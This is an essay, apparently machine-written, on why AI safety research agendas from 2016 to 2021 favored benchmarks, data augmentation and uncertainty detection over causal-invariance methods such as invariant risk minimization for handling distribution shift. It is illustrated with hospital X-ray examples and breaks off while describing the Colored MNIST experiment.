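# Why machine learning safety research on distribution shift favored benchmarks and augmentation over causal invariance

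## Distribution shift and the two kinds of remedy

Distribution shift is any difference between the examples a machine learning model learned from and the data it encounters in use. For instance, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a self-driving car trained in California may have to drive in snow. Theoretical guarantees of good performance assume that both sets of data come from the same source, but in practice they often don't. AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it, took up distribution shift as a core problem in the mid-2010s, partly because a model can be both wrong and confident on unfamiliar data.

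*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a common notation in which p0 is the training distribution and p* is the distribution in use. Each covers pairs of an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and a label y, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Inputs from p0 are in-distribution; inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The probability of a pair is p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), and either factor can change between training and use. The factor p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each label is given the input.

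### Covariate shift and concept shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose hospital A trains a pneumonia model on patients of whom 98% are adults and 2% are children. The model errs on 5% of adults and 40% of children. Among 1,000 patients at A, it makes 49 errors on adults and 8 on children, an error rate of 5.7%. Hospital B treats as many children as adults. Among 1,000 patients there, the model makes 25 errors on adults and 200 on children, an error rate of 22.5%. Given a patient's scan and age, the probability of pneumonia is the same at both hospitals. The error rate is higher at B because the model saw few children in training, and training it on more scans of children would fix this.

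Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). Suppose both hospitals now see the same mix of scans. Of every 100 scans with a faint shadow, Hospital A labels 30 as pneumonia. Hospital B labels 70, because it counts a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentions pneumonia as a possibility. A model trained at A predicts "no pneumonia" for faint shadows, which is wrong for 30% of them at A and 70% at B. No amount of extra data from A would help, and neither would unlabeled scans from B, since they look just like A's.

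Something similar happened to Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At one hospital, their software for reading radiologists' reports gave positive labels more readily than other software or human curators did elsewhere. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call such a case annotation shift and see no clear solution except tedious relabeling. They add that data from actual use come without correct labels, so a hospital may not notice the damage.

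Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used the same term for different kinds of shift and different terms for the same kind. They reserve "covariate shift" for tasks in which the input causes the label. In diagnosis, the label usually causes the input, because the disease causes what the scan shows. One might then expect p(x|y), how a diseased lung looks on a scan, to stay the same across hospitals. If the disease becomes rarer, p(y|x) changes even though the definition of the disease has not.

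A change in how common a disease is can greatly change the probability that a patient with a given image feature has it. For example, a cloudy patch might appear on 80% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of scans without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the patch has an 81% chance of having pneumonia where 34.2% of scans come from pneumonia cases, but a 9% chance where 1.2% do. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this change in prevalence prior probability shift and distinguish it from concept shift, but it also counts as concept shift under the broader test of whether p(y|x) changes. Differences between scanners are also classified inconsistently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats them as covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues call them acquisition shift because the patient's anatomy is the same and only the measurement differs.

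### Why ordinary training uses spurious correlations

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A developer wants a model f with low expected error on all the data it will be used on, but has only a sample of n examples. Training therefore minimizes the average error on the sample, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on one example (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). If the examples come from several sources, ERM pools them and ignores which source each one came from.

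Each such place is an environment, or domain, meaning a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one camera. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that improves predictions on the training data but can vanish or reverse elsewhere. ERM minimizes only the average loss on the training data, so it has no way to distinguish a spurious link from a sound one.

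The cloudy patch shows how this happens. The prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2% come from two of the three hospital systems that Zech and colleagues studied, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A model that can tell which hospital took a scan can estimate an 81% probability of disease for a patch at Mount Sinai and 9% at the NIH, which lowers its average error on the pooled data. At a third hospital, its guess about where the scan came from doesn't help and may make its predictions worse.

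A neural network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it. The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) A rule that ranked patients by hospital, without using the image, scored 0.861. At the third system, in Indiana, the trained model's AUC fell to 0.815.

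Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new scans from the same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
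|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on scans from the training hospitals, and every uneven mixture did worse in Indiana than the even one. A developer who tested only on held-out scans from the training hospitals would have picked the model that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are rough, but their direction agrees with other work. The COVID-19 X-ray models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance at new hospital systems.

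In the same study, however, the model trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than a model trained on NIH data alone (0.725) or on Mount Sinai data alone (0.756). The margins of error overlap, but the more varied data seems to have helped even though it also let the model learn the shortcut.

ERM can rely on a spurious feature even when the sound evidence is complete, unlike the evidence in a chest X-ray. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed this with a task that sorted handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Each digit came with an added "background" value that tended to agree with the class in training and always disagreed with it in the test. Although the digit alone determined the class, test accuracy was lower when the background agreed with the class more strongly in training.

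They traced the failure to the imbalance between the many examples in which background and class agree and the few in which they do not. A classifier can use the background to classify the majority and the digit to classify the exceptions, which is easier to fit than using the digit for every example. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model during training, also gives the background weight early and reduces that weight slowly. In easy tasks where neither effect was present, the linear classifiers they analyzed ignored the background.

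### Two kinds of remedy

One kind of remedy is to train a model on more varied data, or to test it on such data. Researchers build benchmarks, which are shared test sets with blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual inputs, to measure how much accuracy a model loses. They augment the training data with altered copies so that the model learns to disregard the alterations. They also pretrain on a large general dataset before training on the task. Where a model will fail regardless, they try to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person or a fallback. These methods all keep ERM and require no theory of what causes what, but someone must foresee the changes that matter or collect data broad enough to contain them. For example, randomly changing the brightness of images will not teach a pneumonia model to stop recognizing hospitals if three-quarters of the image identifies the hospital in other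 ways.

The other response, causal invariance, looks for relations that stay the same when conditions change. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the example of using data from ten countries, with each record marked by country, to predict well in all other countries. The method looks for a set of inputs such that the distribution of the label, given those inputs, is the same in all ten. The direct causes of the label form such a set, provided that a change of country does not affect the label directly or alter how the causes produce it. The records must be marked by country because pooling them can hide differences between countries. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the best-known training method of this kind, uses photographs of cows as an illustration. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on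 grass and 90% in another's, the pooled photographs show only a strong link between cows and green. Separating the photographs by country shows that the link varies, which is a reason to distrust it.

Augmentation and causal invariance both rely on claims that some features don't matter to the label. With augmentation, the designer supplies these claims by hand, while causal invariance tries to infer them from differences between environments. The guarantee of causal invariance no longer holds if the labeling rule changes, because that changes the mechanism. Causal invariance also fits medical diagnosis awkwardly, because a cloudy patch is an effect of pneumonia rather than a cause, and the probability that a patch indicates pneumonia fell from 81% to 9% when only prevalence changed.

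By 2021 the contrast was explicit in the literature. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) credited augmentation, pretraining and related techniques with progress on robustness, but found no consensus on a solution. It also discussed the argument that these techniques may not be enough without an underlying causal model.

### The question and the evidence that bears on it

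Safety research on distribution shift mostly favored the first kind of remedy. "Safety research" here means the agendas published from 2016 to 2021, in which researchers set out the problems they thought the field should work on, and the groups that worked from those agendas. It excludes the statisticians and medical imaging researchers quoted above, who studied the same failures for their own reasons. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition of safety that includes fairness, security, trustworthiness and broad access to AI research. By that definition, much of the work on invariance was safety research all along. But a definition that wide leaves no choice of remedy to explain, because someone was working on every method.

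The text of the agendas is the most direct evidence, because it can show what their writers considered and what reasons they gave. Omissions are harder to interpret, since a writer may have left a method out after considering it or without having heard of it.

Economists knew in the 1940s that causal relations stay invariant, but by Bühlmann's account nobody seriously used invariance to infer causes until 2016. The 2016 method needed variables that are meaningful individually, which pixels are not, and the computation it required grew exponentially with the number of variables, as Arjovsky and colleagues observed when they proposed a replacement in 2019. A research agenda from 2016 therefore could not have passed over a working causal method for image classifiers, because none existed, but an agenda from 2021 could have.

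Another kind of evidence is the results available at the time, which include proofs about when invariance methods succeed, measurements of how much augmentation and pretraining helped, and comparisons of the rival methods on the same data. These results show whether a well-informed researcher had grounds for the choice, but not whether those grounds influenced anyone. Testimony from safety researchers who argued for the other approach is better evidence of that. An audit that later finds a benchmark never tested for spurious correlations may show that the field drew the wrong lesson from its results, but it cannot have been a reason for a choice made before it was published.

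## What the safety agendas of 2016 to 2021 said

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, divided research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control, but had no separate heading for distribution shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, later made distribution shift one of five research problems and reviewed methods for it from statistics, econometrics and causal inference as well as machine learning.

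"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by cause. Sometimes the designer gives the system the wrong objective, and sometimes the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often. Distribution shift falls in a third group, where the objective is right and the system still errs because of "insufficient or poorly curated training data or an insufficiently expressive model". That description suggests better data and more expressive models as remedies, but the paper's detailed discussion goes well beyond those two.

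### The two goals of the 2016 agenda

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. A robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because its training included no pets. The paper treats unwarranted confidence as at least as serious as the errors themselves. Some coauthors had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings transcribe noisy ones badly and with high confidence. If a medical classifier is just as confident in a wrong diagnosis, no one has a reason to check it. A learned safety check can also fail silently in this way.

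Amodei and colleagues assumed that a developer has many labeled examples from the training distribution p0 and few or none from p*, the distribution the model encounters in use. They wanted the model to often perform well on p* and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or get a person's input.

A model can recognize when its outputs are unreliable without performing well in new conditions. For example, a speech recognizer might make many mistakes with an unfamiliar accent but mark those transcripts as unreliable. Causal invariance helps only with performance. A model that relies on stable features should make fewer errors in a new setting, but the method provides no warning when those features stop being stable. A safety researcher who cared most about silent failure therefore had a reason to start with detection, whatever the merits of invariance.

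### Reweighting and its untestable assumption

The first method they considered assumes covariate shift, which means that p(y|x) is the same in training and in use. The developer weights each training example by p*(x)/p0(x), so that inputs that will be more common in use count for more. The developer can then use the weighted examples to estimate the model's error rate on p* or to retrain it.

In the previous section's example, children make up 2% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, so each child in A's data gets a weight of 0.50/0.02 = 25, and each adult gets 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51. Among 1,000 patients at A, the model made 49 errors on adults and 8 on children. The weighted total is 49 × 0.51 + 8 × 25, or about 225 errors per 1,000. The developer has therefore estimated the 22.5% error rate at B without using labels from B.

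The estimate depends on only 20 children, though, so two more errors among them would raise it from 22.5% to 27.5%. If A had treated no children, the weight would be infinite and the method would fail. Amodei and colleagues made the general point that the variance of the estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless p0 and p* are close. Reweighting therefore works worst for large shifts, which matter most to safety.

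An alternative is to choose a family of models broad enough to contain the true relation between input and label. A single model then predicts best under both distributions, and the only remaining error comes from the limited sample. A developer could estimate that error by retraining on resampled versions of the data and measuring how much the predictions vary. But the true relation is often more complicated than any model in the family. Large neural networks reduce this problem, in their view, but do not remove it. Even if the family contained every possible computer program, a learner with finite data could only choose among programs up to a certain length.

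Their main objection to both methods was that the covariate shift assumption is "very strong" and "untestable", and they thought its being untestable was especially bad for safety. Without labels from p*, the developer cannot detect a change in p(y|x), such as hospital B's looser labeling of faint shadows.

Amodei and colleagues also considered modeling how the inputs arise, which lets a developer assume that something else stays fixed. For example, p(y) might change while p(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer, or certain variables might remain independent given a third. These assumptions are usually easier to test because they involve more than the missing labels. But the resulting models fail badly when the assumed form of the data is wrong, and the paper cited a large experimental literature showing this.

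The 2016 agenda discussed invariants by that name, but the developer had to choose the invariant in advance. Later causal methods tried to find it by comparing environments.

### Partially specified models and causal identification

A complete and correct model is probably out of reach, so another approach is to make assumptions about only part of the distribution. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a linear regression, y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v, where w* is a list of coefficients, ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs weighted by those coefficients, and v is noise. The only assumption about the noise is that it averages zero at every value of x, or E[v|x] = 0.

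Suppose recovery from an operation takes two extra days for every ten years of age, plus noise that averages zero at every age. The noise may be far more variable among the old than among the young. Given enough data, a hospital with mostly young patients and one with mostly old patients will still find the same slope, and this slope gives the lowest squared error at both. It will also do so at a new hospital as long as the average relation between age and recovery is the same there, even if the noise differs in other ways.

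Economists have developed many tools of this type. One is the instrumental variable, which helps when a hidden factor affects both the input and the outcome. For example, if sicker patients take higher doses of a drug, a simple comparison will make the drug look harmful. A lottery that gives some patients cheaper prescriptions changes their doses but has no other connection to their recovery, so a researcher can use it to isolate the effect of the dose. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put "causal identification" in the heading of its discussion of these tools, but it only listed this causal method among other econometric tools and did not explain how a neural network might use it.

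They gave more space to unsupervised risk estimation, which tries to estimate a model's error rate on new data without labels. One version assumes that certain errors are independent. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each wrong with probability e and their mistakes are independent, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement on 18% of scans therefore implies that each is wrong on 10% of them, provided that both do better than guessing. If disagreement rises to 42% at a new hospital, the error rate there has risen to 30%, and the developer knows this before anyone has labeled a scan. But if both classifiers have learned the same shortcut, such as recognizing the hospital, they will make the same mistakes and the estimate will be too low.

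Risk estimation was appealing because it could work even under very large shifts. When the new data look nothing like the old, good predictions may be impossible, but the method only has to indicate that the error is probably high. This again serves the second goal.

Amodei and colleagues called partially specified models "potentially promising" but had two doubts about their feasibility. Econometricians had done most of the work, so the methods were underdeveloped in machine learning. It was also unclear whether the methods could "meaningfully scale" to complex applications or would stay limited to simple situations and conservative predictions. These are the clearest reasons in the agendas for hesitating over such methods. Nobody argued that causal assumptions were mistaken or irrelevant to safety.

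### Many training distributions, and a "unifying view"

Amodei and colleagues gave the shortest theoretical treatment to the approach closest to what the field later did, which was to train on several distributions in the hope that a model that does well on all of them will also do well on a new one. One of the authors had found this to work in speech recognition. They also described an engineering version, in which developers work out how to collect representative training sets and then test the model on data very different from any of them. Even with this version, they wanted the system to detect situations its training had not covered.

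"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested combining training on several distributions with any of its earlier ideas. Combining it with partially specified models would have come close to invariant risk minimization (IRM). The paper did not develop the suggestion and contains no method that compares environments to discard unstable features.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" returned to causal ideas near the end of its discussion of distribution shift, under the heading of a unifying view. Some of its authors had found it helpful to treat distribution shift as a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if the world had been different. On this view, asking how a pneumonia model would perform at another hospital resembles asking how it would have performed if the same patients had gone there. The paper said its authors were "excited by recent work" that applied counterfactual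 reasoning to machine learning, but that much remained to be done before it could handle high-dimensional and complex settings.

The 2016 agenda cited a 2013 study of counterfactual reasoning in online advertising by Léon Bottou and others. Bottou later co-wrote the paper that introduced IRM and helped develop causal invariance for neural networks.

The other half of the unifying view came from software engineering, where a component has a contract stating what it will do under which conditions. Most machine learning systems have a very brittle implicit contract, because they are sure to work only when training and test data come from the same distribution. Amodei and colleagues wanted weaker conditions that developers could reason about more easily. Partially specified models were one way to get them, since only the specified parts of the distribution would have to match.

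The summary that follows covers well-specified models, partially specified models and training on multiple distributions, but leaves out counterfactual reasoning, which some of the authors considered a unifying idea.

### What the 2016 agenda asked people to build

The experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed were narrower than their review. They suggested training a leading speech recognition system on a standard dataset and then making it well calibrated on other test sets, such as noisy or accented speech, so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. The results on those test sets had to be calibrated but "not necessarily good", and performance on the original data could not drop.

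"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) called for models that could estimate their own performance, or bounds on it, on unfamiliar data. It said that a single method that did this for speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision would inspire confidence. It also proposed placing a learning agent in an environment where the agent must interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond sensibly to its own estimates of transcription error.

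All of these experiments concern the second goal, and none requires a causal method. They suit the agenda's purpose of identifying problems "ready for experimentation today". A graduate student could start on the speech project at once, using existing test sets and a clear measure of success. Counterfactual reasoning for raw audio would have been harder to start on because, according to the agenda itself, no one knew how to scale it. The agenda thus presented calibration as the next thing to work on and causal ideas as an interesting direction.

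### MIRI and DeepMind

In the same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published their own agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They called their version of the problem "inductive ambiguity identification" and judged the underlying technical challenge to be the same as in *Concrete Problems*. They wanted a system to notice when its training data do not settle how to classify a new case, and then to ask a person.

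Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem with a well-known parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network learned to classify by brightness, which was only spuriously correlated with the type of tank. They wanted the system to detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification, rather than look for invariant features.

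They had good reason in this example. Comparing environments helps only if the strength of the spurious link varies between them. In the parable, brightness and tank type agree in every picture, so no comparison within the data could show which of them matters. Finding out would require a new label or outside knowledge about tanks.

They discussed KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning more fully than any other method. The learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible and classifies a case only if all of them agree. For a picture of an American tank in sunshine, the hypothesis about tank type and the hypothesis about brightness disagree, so the learner outputs a special symbol and a person supplies the answer. Under certain conditions, such a learner needs a person's answer only a limited number of times and never makes a critical error. But efficient versions existed only for simple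 sets of hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses had to be correct. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the blog version of a talk on the agenda, outlined six problems and gave a technical treatment of the one that KWIK learning addresses.

Taylor and colleagues used causal counterfactuals for a different problem, distinguishing the intended consequences of a plan from its side effects. They suggested that the causal structure of a system's model of the world might help make this distinction. They knew the tools of causal inference but did not propose them for distribution shift.

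A year later, researchers at DeepMind built a set of small test environments for safety problems. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) explained that the right dataset had often sped up empirical research in machine learning, as MNIST and ImageNet had for image classification, and that AI safety had no comprehensive suite of its own. They were arguing for benchmarks in general, before anyone had a causal method for neural networks that benchmarks could have displaced.

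"AI Safety Gridworlds" tests distribution shift with a grid in which an agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge to reach a goal. The agent learns on one layout, but in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower, so an agent that has memorized its route walks into the lava. Leike and colleagues wrote that the agent could sense the lava and react to it, or plan a path that stays as far from the lava as possible in case something has moved. For further research, they suggested methods from robust control, training that accounts for risk, and better estimates of uncertainty in neural networks.

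"AI Safety Gridworlds" stresses that the agent in its lava test should not train on many different layouts, since the test would then require little generalization. This rule excludes causal invariance methods, which need at least two environments to compare, so the test could not have shown whether they work. The test also offered little support for training on broad data, the strategy that later prevailed.

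In September 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog. In its first post, announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns giving a system the right goal, and assurance concerns understanding and controlling it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates robustness with a robot vacuum that breaks a vase because it never encountered one in training and does not know that vases are fragile. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, grouped safety problems under the same three headings. The scheme helped establish robustness as one of the main divisions of the field, but it classifies problems, so it is compatible with any remedy for distribution shift.

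### The 2021 agenda

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues described *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems, with five years of hindsight. The paper groups the problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the last of which covers the wider setting in which people use AI. It focuses on "cases where greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety" and on problems that looked likely to become harder during the decade for other reasons.

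"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) shifted the emphasis from general differences between the training distribution p0 and the test distribution p* to rare and extreme events. It called these events Black Swans and described the distributions that produce them as long-tailed. One example was the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to market anomalies and a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. In another, a self-driving car should recognize a stop sign that is tilted, partly hidden or made of lights, but ignore one that is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

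Removing a misleading background feature would not be enough to handle these examples. A stop sign's shape and color cause drivers to stop in nearly all circumstances, but a model that had learned exactly this relation would still be wrong about the shirt. The agenda's examples therefore favored methods that expose a model to more varied data. They also left out cases like the hospital scanner, where the data are ordinary and the model has learned the wrong thing from them.

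Hendrycks and colleagues first recommended more benchmarks. They cited three existing ones, including ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. They asked for new tests with unusual and extreme shifts, some simulated, and preferred "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones. They also wanted environments that change irreversibly or react to the system's outputs.

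The 2021 agenda proposed improving models on such tests through data. Its argument was that the performance of many systems was "largely shaped by data and parameter count", so researchers could create highly unusual but helpful sources of data. New augmentation techniques and simulations could supply inputs that are hard or impossible to collect naturally. This is the closest the agenda comes to stating a reason for working on data instead of on a different training objective. The reason is based on experience, since data and parameter count had driven most past progress and further effort should therefore go into data.

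"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) argued that scale alone would not be enough, since models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed in rare road situations. It proposed finding more unusual data and letting models adapt after deployment. The same failures could also be read as evidence that ordinary training learns the wrong relations, but the paper did not discuss that interpretation.

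*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) came close to causal invariance in one passage, which asked researchers to look beyond classification to "competent errors", in which an agent skillfully carries out the wrong routine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes an experiment of this kind. An agent learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. The link between the coin and the right side of the level was a spurious correlation, like the brightness of the tank pictures. The remedies listed are more diverse training data, agents that remain uncertain about which goal is meant, and research into what makes a model prefer one goal to another.

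The monitoring half of the 2021 agenda addressed the second goal from 2016. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted anomaly detectors that would warn operators of hazards, trigger a safe fallback and expose new kinds of misuse. False alarms had to be rare, because operators learn to ignore a system that raises too many. The researchers also wanted better calibration, especially on data unlike the training data, which the speech experiment of 2016 had required.

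An appendix rated each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Robustness to Black Swans scored two on every count. Anomaly detection scored three for importance, two for neglect and three for tractability. A three for tractability meant that a large effort would be very fruitful and some gains were obviously within reach, while a one meant that large efforts would achieve little at present, possibly because of conceptual bottlenecks. The paper also suggested that newcomers might be more useful on popular problems that were ready for work than on conceptually blocked ones. Anyone who thought causal invariance was conceptually blocked could have passed over it for the same reason. But the ratings apply to problems, not methods, so they don't include a judgment on causal invariance.

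### Dates, authors and the missing method

The 2021 agenda names no causal invariance method in its text, appendix or 210 references. Given the dates, this omission is more significant than the earlier ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Statisticians publish a method that infers causes from invariance, for variables that are meaningful individually |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues publish their agendas |
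| November 2017 | Leike and colleagues release their gridworlds |
| September 2018 | DeepMind researchers publish their three-part scheme |
| First half of 2019 | ImageNet-C appears at a machine learning conference |
| July 2019 | IRM appears |
| 2020 | AugMix, an augmentation method for images, appears at the same conference |
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues publish their agenda |

By the time IRM appeared, safety researchers already treated uncertainty and detection as central problems and had begun to build test suites, and image researchers had ImageNet-C. The 2021 agenda, however, came out about two years after IRM, late enough to take it into account.

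The 2021 agenda also omits importance weighting, instrumental variables and partially specified models, which had taken up much of the discussion in 2016, as well as the view of distribution shift as a counterfactual. The remaining methods were ones that deep learning researchers could apply directly to large neural networks. If the objection had been to causality in particular, the other statistical tools would probably have stayed. A general preference for methods that already worked at scale explains the pattern better, and it fits the doubts that Amodei and colleagues had expressed about scaling.

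The 2021 agenda probably also reflected its authors' own research. Dan Hendrycks was first author of two of the three robustness benchmarks it cited as existing work, and of both augmentation methods it cited as models for new ones. Jacob Steinhardt co-authored one of those benchmarks and one of those methods. These citations suggest that the agenda extended a research program its authors were already pursuing.

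Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both the 2016 and the 2021 agendas. They must have known that causal reasoning might bear on distribution shift, because the 2016 agenda proposed it as a unifying view. But that agenda attributed the view only to "some of the authors", without naming them, so Steinhardt and Schulman may never have shared it. They may also have lost interest as larger models and better augmentation produced results, or considered IRM and found it unconvincing. The 2021 agenda does not show which explanation is correct, because Hendrycks and colleagues called their list of problems non-exhaustive and gave no reasons for the methods they left out.

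## Theory: what causal invariance guarantees and when the guarantees fail

Causal invariance assumes that an outcome Y is generated as Y = g(X_S*, ε), where S* is the set of Y's direct causes, X_S* are their values, g is a function, and ε is noise independent of the causes. As long as g and the noise distribution stay the same across environments, so does p(y|x_S*), and a predictor that uses only the causes will also work in environments that supplied no training data. The hard part is finding the causes, or other features with the same invariance, from data.

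### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reversed this reasoning. Since causes have a stable relation to the outcome, a researcher can search for stable relations to infer something about the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes measurements of the outcome Y and a set of other variables from several environments. For every subset S of those variables, including the empty one, it tests whether p(y|x_S) is the same in all the environments. A fast version of the test fits one regression of Y on S to the pooled data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. The method reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

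The method reports only variables that appear in every subset that passes the invariance test. Suppose the test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time. The set of true causes is invariant, so it passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, every reported variable is a true cause. The method therefore has at least a 95% probability of reporting no false causes, though it may miss true ones.

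Peters and colleagues applied the test to data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes, so the empty subset failed. The difference was no longer significant after conditioning on a second gene's activity, so the second gene passed as a possible cause.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, loosely modeled on skin cancer, in which the method misses a cause. The outcome Y is the sum of two causes, X1 and X2, and some noise. Two symptoms, X3 and X4, each equal Y plus their own noise. Suppose a researcher has data on two groups of patients that differ only in the average of X1. The eight subsets of variables that include X1 pass the test, while the eight without it fail because the other variables cannot fully account for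 the difference in Y between the groups. X1 is the only variable that all the passing subsets share, so the method reports X1 as a cause but misses X2, which has the same distribution in both groups.

### Environment labels and pixels

Invariant causal prediction cannot identify any causes from a single environment because, with nothing to compare, the empty subset of predictors passes the invariance test. Each new environment can only add to the causes the method can identify. If imperfect labels mix examples from two environments, the method may identify fewer causes but will still avoid false ones.

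Constructing environments after the data has been collected is harder. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which relations are stable. Splitting the data by an effect of the outcome can break the stable relation. For instance, if a hospital divides its patients by whether they later needed intensive care, patients with the same risk factors will have a higher rate of disease in one group than in the other. A split is safe only if the variable used to make it is not an effect of the outcome, for example because it comes earlier in time.

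Much of the data that machine learning researchers used had no labels for the conditions under which each example was collected. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that researchers routinely shuffle their examples. The handwritten digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. This discarded the information about what varied between writers. Augmentation doesn't need that information, because it works by altering existing images, for example by blurring or cropping them. But a safety researcher who wanted to try causal invariance often had to find or collect suitable data first.

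The other obstacle was that searching over subsets of inputs does not work for pixels. An image of 14 by 14 pixels with a red and a green channel has 392 input values, which have about 10^118 subsets. A faster search would not solve the problem, because a cow may stand anywhere in a photograph, so no fixed subset of pixels is the right one. A method for images has to learn the relevant features before it can test whether they are stable.

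### The IRM objective and its practical version

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns features and enforces their stability at the same time. It divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) is the model's average error, or risk, in environment e when it applies Φ and then w. The objective is:

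minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

Ordinary training (ERM) minimizes the sum. The condition rules out features whose best use depends on the environment, such as the background color in the cow photographs. The best classifier would rely on that color more heavily in one country than in the other, so no single w is best in both.

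The condition is expensive to enforce, because every change to Φ requires solving a new training problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

Here Φ produces the whole prediction, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient ∇ is the rate at which the risk in environment e changes as w moves away from 1. If it is positive, shrinking the predictions would reduce the error in that environment, and if it is negative, the predictions are too weak. At zero, no rescaling helps. The gradient is squared to penalize deviations in both directions. The weight of the penalty is λ. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training, and larger values reduce accuracy on the training data in exchange for stability.

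### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a task they built from MNIST. The model has to sort digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. The color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A model that used only the color would be 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test.

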